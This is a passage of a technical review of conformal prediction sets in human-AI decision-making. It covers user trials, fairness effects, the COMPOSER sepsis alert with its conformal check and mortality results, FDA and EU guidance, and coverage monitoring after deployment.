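In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. They divided 600 people among four conditions: no help, the classifier's top suggestion, its top ten suggestions, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had damaged with blur, snow or frost effects. Only the top-one and top-ten suggestions came with the classifier's probabilities.

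| Images | Average set | No help | Top suggestion | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | varied | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and damaged, shorter sets | 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and damaged, longer sets | 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Overall, the sets were only slightly better than the other kinds of help, and this advantage depended on the mix of images. On damaged images that were still easy for the classifier, people were right 80% of the time with sets, compared with 90% with only the top suggestion. People took about 20 minutes on average, and those with sets or ten suggestions took slightly longer than the others.

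The sets did best on the hard, damaged images, where the classifier's first choice was nearly always wrong. But in the sample the researchers had selected, the sets still contained the right label for 90% of these images and 95% of all the damaged images. In other samples of damaged images, coverage was about 80%. The experiment may therefore overstate how much sets help with unfamiliar images.

People did no better with a list of 91 labels than with no list. The lists probably helped some people and distracted others. Some people may have ignored the list, but few said they ignored the predictions altogether, and 48% of those given sets chose all their answers for the damaged images from the sets.

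Hard images tend to get longer sets, so lower accuracy with long sets doesn't prove that their length causes mistakes. Cresswell and colleagues tested this by lengthening the sets for the Reddit comments from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop of only 1.2 standard errors. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) provide better evidence in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected answers for every set the method could produce for each image. Except on very easy images, people chose more accurately from smaller sets, as long as these contained the right answer.

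### When the right answer is missing

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, first compared prediction sets with single suggestions. They showed 30 people the same 18 small photographs, giving 15 people sets and the other 15 a single suggestion for each photograph. Both groups were right 76% of the time, although for a third of the photographs the suggestion was wrong and the set contained the correct label. In the abstract, they nevertheless describe the results as evidence that sets improve performance. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People given sets trusted the model more (8.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.9) without being more accurate, which would be worrying in a medical tool.

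The second study, with 60 people, compared ordinary prediction sets with a version that sometimes shows no set and leaves the decision to the person. For three of the 15 photographs, the ordinary set omitted the right label and the other version showed no set. People who saw the misleading sets chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time, so they were right at most 7% of the time. Judging from the overall scores, people who saw no set were right about 28% of the time on the same photographs.

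Three hand-picked photographs can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a prediction set that omits the correct answer can steer people away from it, even though some of them would have found it alone. Nothing on the screen tells people which sets are wrong.

### Forcing people to choose from the set

In an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could reject it, at every useful error level. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about distorted images in 16 categories. The strict version limited them to the labels in the set, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and then any remaining label. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

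Choosing an answer outside the prediction set can help only when the set omits the right answer. If coverage is 95%, someone who rejects sets at random rejects the right answer 19 times out of 20. The freedom to leave the set helps people only if they can tell which sets are wrong, and these participants apparently couldn't do so well enough.

The strict version also limits accuracy to the coverage rate, so the best error level has to balance short sets against missing answers. To find it, the researchers assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it, and that someone who fails would also fail with a larger set. Each answer therefore provides information about many error levels. The method finds the level at which people make the fewest mistakes, but a hospital using it would no longer set the miss rate itself.

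The strict version would be hard to defend in a clinic, because a doctor who knows the right diagnosis could not enter it if the set omitted it. A later paper, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), studies how to limit cases like this, in which someone who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system.

### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

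A hospital might try to treat patient groups fairly by giving each its own threshold, so that all have the same coverage. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this also benefits each group equally. In their trial, 600 participants judged occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. The groups consisted of the people being judged, who correspond to patients, not the participants.

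The table shows the odds of a right answer with sets divided by the odds without help. A value of 1.34 means the odds were 34% higher with sets, and a value below 1 means they were lower.

| Task | Group | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
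| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Speech | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Speech | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equalising coverage widened the gap in benefit between groups on all three tasks. In the photograph task, separate thresholds reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. But the classifier was less accurate for some groups, which needed longer sets to reach the target coverage, so the largest gap in average set size grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Because people choose less well from long sets, these groups benefited least.

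The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The two values of 0.91 are not statistically significant, and the researchers report the largest gap between groups descriptively, without testing whether its increase could be due to chance. However, they registered the prediction in advance, and the results of all three tasks were consistent with it.

They recommend equalising set size instead. That is risky in medicine, because shortening the sets for a group that is hard to diagnose means omitting the right diagnosis more often. Their trial counted every mistake equally, so its results don't reflect how serious a missed diagnosis can be. Improving the classifier for that group would avoid the choice between long sets and missed diagnoses.

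In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, extended the comparison to five conformal methods and added a task about predicting income, with groups defined by race. Their decision-makers were language models. The human results in the paper come from the earlier trial:

| Task | People, one threshold | People, separate thresholds | Language models, one threshold | Language models, separate thresholds |
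|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Speech | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Each figure is the difference in benefit between the group that gained most and the group that gained least. The results from models and from people show the same method to be less fair, but differ on how much less. For biographies, the models show almost no difference between the methods. Liu and colleagues sensibly present the models as a cheap first check, not a replacement for human trials.

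Across the tasks, methods with more equal coverage tended to give less equal benefits, while methods with more equal set sizes gave more equal benefits. The best compromise between fairness and accuracy was a method that groups labels of similar difficulty and gives each group its own threshold. This method may be worth testing with doctors, but the evidence for it so far comes from language models.

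### Why the results may not carry over to doctors

The closest studies with clinicians tested AI advice other than prediction sets. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), hospital clinicians used a program that sometimes withheld its prediction. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from over-relying on the program but increased false negatives. A conformal answer of "present or absent" also withholds a decision, so researchers should check whether doctors read it as "absent".

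Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists who saw a language model's advice in different formats (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). According to a news report, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The list had no coverage guarantee, but it would look much like a prediction set to a doctor.

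Doctors also have information that the classifier lacks, unlike the lay participants in the image experiments, who judged the same picture as the classifier. A doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and read old notes. If the set is {cholecystitis, dyspepsia} and the patient had their gallbladder removed years ago, the doctor can immediately rule out cholecystitis. Doctors may therefore be much better than lay participants at recognising a wrong set, in which case forcing them to choose from it could reduce accuracy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) treats the design of sets for experts with such knowledge as an open question.

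The same paper points out that decision theory doesn't determine how best to use a set. Suppose that missing a case of appendicitis is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. The scan is then worthwhile whenever the chance of appendicitis exceeds 5%. A doctor can check this from a calibrated probability but not from a set. The threshold from the example of 19 calibration patients would leave appendicitis off the list at a probability of 35%, although the doctor should clearly order the scan.

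The lay participants had to give one answer, whereas a doctor can order another test or treat two conditions at once. In the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, they also learned after each case whether their answer was right, which may have taught them how far to trust the sets. A doctor may never learn the true diagnosis.

In multi-label diagnosis, several findings can be true and the doctor has to judge each one, so a shorter list doesn't make the choice easier in the way it does when only one diagnosis can be correct. The length of a containment list also depends on how many findings the patient has, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a harder case. Inner and outer sets avoid this problem, but the search found no study that tested them with doctors.

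Hui lists a study with expert and novice radiologists as future work for the catheter program. A useful version would draw patients at random, so that the sets miss as often as they would in practice. It would compare how radiologists perform with prediction sets, with calibrated probabilities, and with no help. It would also have to count missed and false findings separately, because a doctor who accepts every item on a long list will miss little but overtreat many patients.

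## Use in hospitals and what regulators ask for

COMPOSER is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient's data look familiar enough for it to make a prediction, not to produce a list of diagnoses. It went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022, and researchers there later reported fewer deaths from sepsis than they had expected.

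### The conformal check in COMPOSER

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how the program works. Every hour it collects a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background details, 40 variables in all, and gives less weight to old measurements. A neural network compresses these data into 40 numbers. The conformal check then works as follows:

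1. Before deployment, the developers choose two reference sets of equal size from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
2. The program measures how similar the new patient's numbers are to those of every case in each set. The lower the total similarity, the higher the nonconformity score.
3. The p-value for each set is the share of its cases that fit at least as badly as the new patient.
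4. If either p-value is above 0.05, another network calculates the risk of sepsis, and a high risk triggers an alert. If neither is, the output is "indeterminate".

Suppose the septic and non-septic sets each have 200 cases. If 6 septic cases and 30 non-septic cases fit as badly as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.15. The patient gets a risk score because one p-value is above 0.05. If only 8 non-septic cases fit that badly, both p-values are below 0.05 and the result is indeterminate.

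This resembles class-conditional conformal prediction with two labels, where "indeterminate" corresponds to the empty set. But COMPOSER uses the p-values only to accept or reject the data. In the example, only "no sepsis" passed, yet the risk score, which has no coverage guarantee, could still trigger an alert.

The 0.05 limit also does not guarantee how often the program rejects a patient's data. A guarantee would require the reference cases to be exchangeable with new ones, but the developers searched for the set of reference cases that gave the best predictions, with extra weight on not missing sepsis. If the septic reference cases were a random sample, about 5% of septic hours would fail against them, and at most that share could fail against both sets. The actual share was 6.5% to 9.9% in emergency departments and 12.4% to 13.9% in intensive care. The check may still be a useful filter,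 but the evidence for that has to come from test results, not the coverage theorem.

### Results on stored records

The development study used 515,720 hospital stays from UC San Diego and Emory University. About 93,000 served as training data, and the rest formed six test cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments. COMPOSER scored between 0.925 and 0.953, where 1 is perfect, at distinguishing septic from non-septic hours. Between 13% and 38% of its positive predictions were correct, depending on the cohort.

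About 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours were indeterminate. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had indeterminate results for every septic hour. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low risk score. They suggest separating out cases with a lot of missing data, for which a doctor could order more laboratory tests.

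In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network, a reduction of 85.5%. This reduction can't be attributed to the conformal check alone, because the ordinary network also lacked the weighting of old measurements. It is also hard to reconcile with the reported precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct), which was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If these percentages describe the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen by about 84% too, which would make the reduction much less impressive. The false alarm rate and the precision are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

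### Deaths before and after the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER went live with 1,152 from the 145 days after. When COMPOSER predicted a high risk of sepsis, it alerted the patient's nurse, who could notify a doctor, report that treatment was under way or reply that no infection was suspected. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in over half of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering.

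The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the program, adjusting for factors including season, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. The "sepsis bundle" is a set of recommended steps that includes prompt antibiotics, fluids and blood tests.

| Measure | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER (95% interval) | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
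| Full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9–58.8%) | 59.3% |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 58.0% | 57.5% (46.7–68.2%) | 55.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a 17% relative reduction, or about 22 fewer deaths. Use of the full bundle was 5.0 percentage points higher (2.4 to 8.0).

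More than half of the mortality reduction comes from the model's forecast that mortality would rise from 10.3% to 11.4%. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, less than one standard error. A rise was plausible because the period after the launch ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the model had only 23 months of earlier data to learn the seasonal pattern from, all during the pandemic.

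The definition of sepsis may also have exaggerated the benefit. To count as septic, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and an alert makes both more likely. If doctors began treating milder infections this way, the death rate among "septic" patients would fall even if no additional patients survived. The number of patients with sepsis did rise, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while sepsis deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. But winter could explain the rise, and the two groups had similar ages, lactate levels and organ function, so the benefit may still have been real. Counting deaths among all emergency patients would avoid the problem.

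Boussina and colleagues suggest faster antibiotics as the mechanism. Patients whose nurse chose to notify a doctor got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than those whose nurse closed the alert without answering. But patients whose nurse suspected no infection also got them 13 hours sooner than that comparison group, although chance could explain this result. The comparison group was small and probably unusual, so this is weak evidence that notifying the doctor led to faster antibiotics.

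Even if the program saved lives, the study can't separate the effect of the conformal check from the effects of the other changes introduced with it. The hospitals also trained nurses, surveyed them about their needs, and adjusted the algorithm during a silent trial in which doctors reviewed its output. Both departments used the whole package at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, add that staff may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed, and that mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

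Other sepsis alerts have had similar results. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14% lower mortality among flagged patients in London and does not mention a conformal check. To measure the check's own effect, researchers would have to randomise patients or wards to the same alert with or without it. They should also follow patients who turn out not to have sepsis, whom the San Diego study left out, since unnecessary antibiotics can harm them. Ideally, independent researchers would run the trial. According to UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2024), four of the San Diego researchers co-founded a company that sells decision-support tools.

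By January 2024, the hospitals were also using COMPOSER in many inpatient units, although the 2021 paper had warned that the algorithm was not optimised for ordinary wards. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version in which a language model reads the patient's notes when the risk score is close to the alert threshold. Adding the language model reduced false alarms, and the system did about as well in live use as on stored records. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) covers a different tool that uses language models to assess the care that patients with severe sepsis received. Neither study tests the conformal check separately.

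### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some medical AI as devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. US law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, so programs that read X-rays or electrocardiograms don't qualify. The software must also let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doubts doctors can do this when decisions are time-critical, which could include responses to sepsis alerts. A program that suggests diagnosis codes from written records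 is more likely to be exempt.

For AI that does count as a device, the most relevant text is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It is a draft, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. Finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft recommends that developers

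- give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, allowing for repeated measurements from the same patient;
- analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment;
- explain how they chose any thresholds and calibrated the model's output;
- describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" in the public summary, where this applies.

In the sections on validation, labelling, monitoring and the public summary, the agency doesn't ask for a coverage guarantee. It doesn't rule one out, so a developer could present coverage as one measure of performance. The guarantee would not replace a clinical test, because the agency wants evidence from the intended patients and the guarantee only assumes that they resemble the calibration cases.

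The FDA generally doesn't accept a point estimate in the main analysis, but a developer can instead show that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceeds a goal set in advance. A conformal predictor that works exactly as designed could fail this test. With a 90% goal and 1,000 independent test patients, the prediction sets would have to contain the truth for at least 918 patients. A predictor whose true coverage is 90% would achieve this only about 3% of the time, compared with about 94% of the time if its true coverage is 93%. The developer therefore has to calibrate for a higher coverage rate than the goal.

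The draft also warns that quality-control programs may discard difficult cases as "low-quality". It recommends reporting how many cases the program drops and testing the worst case, in which the model would have got all of them wrong. The same test would suit COMPOSER's indeterminate results and any method that counts undecided answers as correct. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER's sensitivity was 78.9% per septic hour. If that figure excludes indeterminate hours, and 13.9% of septic hours were indeterminate, counting those hours as missed gives a worst case of 68%.

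For programs that help doctors interpret images, the FDA typically relies on studies comparing doctors' readings with and without the program. Prediction sets need the same kind of study. Drafted reports and other generated text may get separate rules, since the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August (FDA, 2026).

### European rules and the FUTURE-AI guideline

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and in line with its intended use. Neither law requires prediction sets or a minimum coverage rate, nor does it prevent a manufacturer from offering coverage as evidence.

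FUTURE-AI is an international consensus guideline without legal force. According to Kladny and colleagues, its traceability requirements include calibrated uncertainty outputs. Whether a prediction set would satisfy this depends on what "calibrated" means. If the stated error rate must match the observed one, a conformal predictor with good measured coverage qualifies. If each diagnosis must come with an accurate probability, neither a list of diagnoses nor conformal p-values would qualify.

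### Monitoring a predictor in use

Coverage can fall after launch as patients, equipment or coding habits change. The FDA draft suggests monitoring patient demographics, disease frequency, missing or corrupted data and user behaviour. In San Diego, a dashboard tracks whether the median of each input stays within limits based on the training data. This can detect a change of units or a broken data feed, but it can miss a problem that affects only one patient in ten, because the median hardly moves.

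A conformal predictor provides other signals that don't require confirmed diagnoses, such as the average size of its sets and the share that are empty or indeterminate. Shashikumar and colleagues propose using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results to trigger model updates. A sudden change in any of these signals is a good reason to investigate. Stable figures don't rule out a problem, because the sets can stay small on unfamiliar images, as in the cervical smear study. The figures also can't reveal a change in coding habits, which affects only the labels.

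Hospitals can check whether coverage has fallen only against confirmed diagnoses, which often arrive late. Under the San Diego definition, staff can't confirm a case of sepsis until the patient has had four days of antibiotics. Read literally, the definition would also exclude a patient who died on the second day. For a slow-growing cancer, the delay could be years.

A hospital can overestimate the program's coverage because the program's output affects which patients are diagnosed. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the program lists it for 90 of them. Doctors test those 90 and confirm the disease, but only two of the other ten are diagnosed some other way. The hospital's records then show 90 correct lists out of 92, or 98% coverage for the disease, when the true figure is 90%. To correct this, the hospital would have to test or follow up a random sample of patients regardless of what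 the program listed.

Missing labels also distort recalibration. When the list must contain every true diagnosis, a patient's score comes from the true diagnosis that fits worst. If that diagnosis is missing from the record, the score comes from one that fits better, so the new threshold may be too strict and the lists may omit more true diagnoses. The same can happen if the hospital recalibrates only on patients diagnosed within a week, since these tend to be the clearer cases. Waiting for complete records avoids this, but then the threshold is based on patients from months ago.

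Hospitals need to monitor coverage for longer when a disease is rare. A hospital needs about 250 patients with a confirmed diagnosis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a disease that affects one emergency patient in a hundred, that means 25,000 visits, or three months at the two San Diego departments, which see about 100,000 patients a year. For a disease that affects one in a thousand, it would take two and a half years.

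Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. The San Diego team evaluates sensitivity and precision every two weeks. If a hospital ran 26 independent checks a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. It needs a stricter limit on the false-alarm risk of each check or a method designed for continuous monitoring.

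When coverage really has fallen, the hospital can recalibrate on recent patients, but changing the threshold changes the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that developers submit in advance for such changes. A plan for a conformal predictor could specify which patients enter the calibration set, how long to wait for their diagnoses, how many are needed for each disease, and what coverage the new threshold must reach on separate cases before it is used. The San Diego team plans to retrain its model if performance falls below set limits, but had not needed to when Boussina and colleagues published their results.
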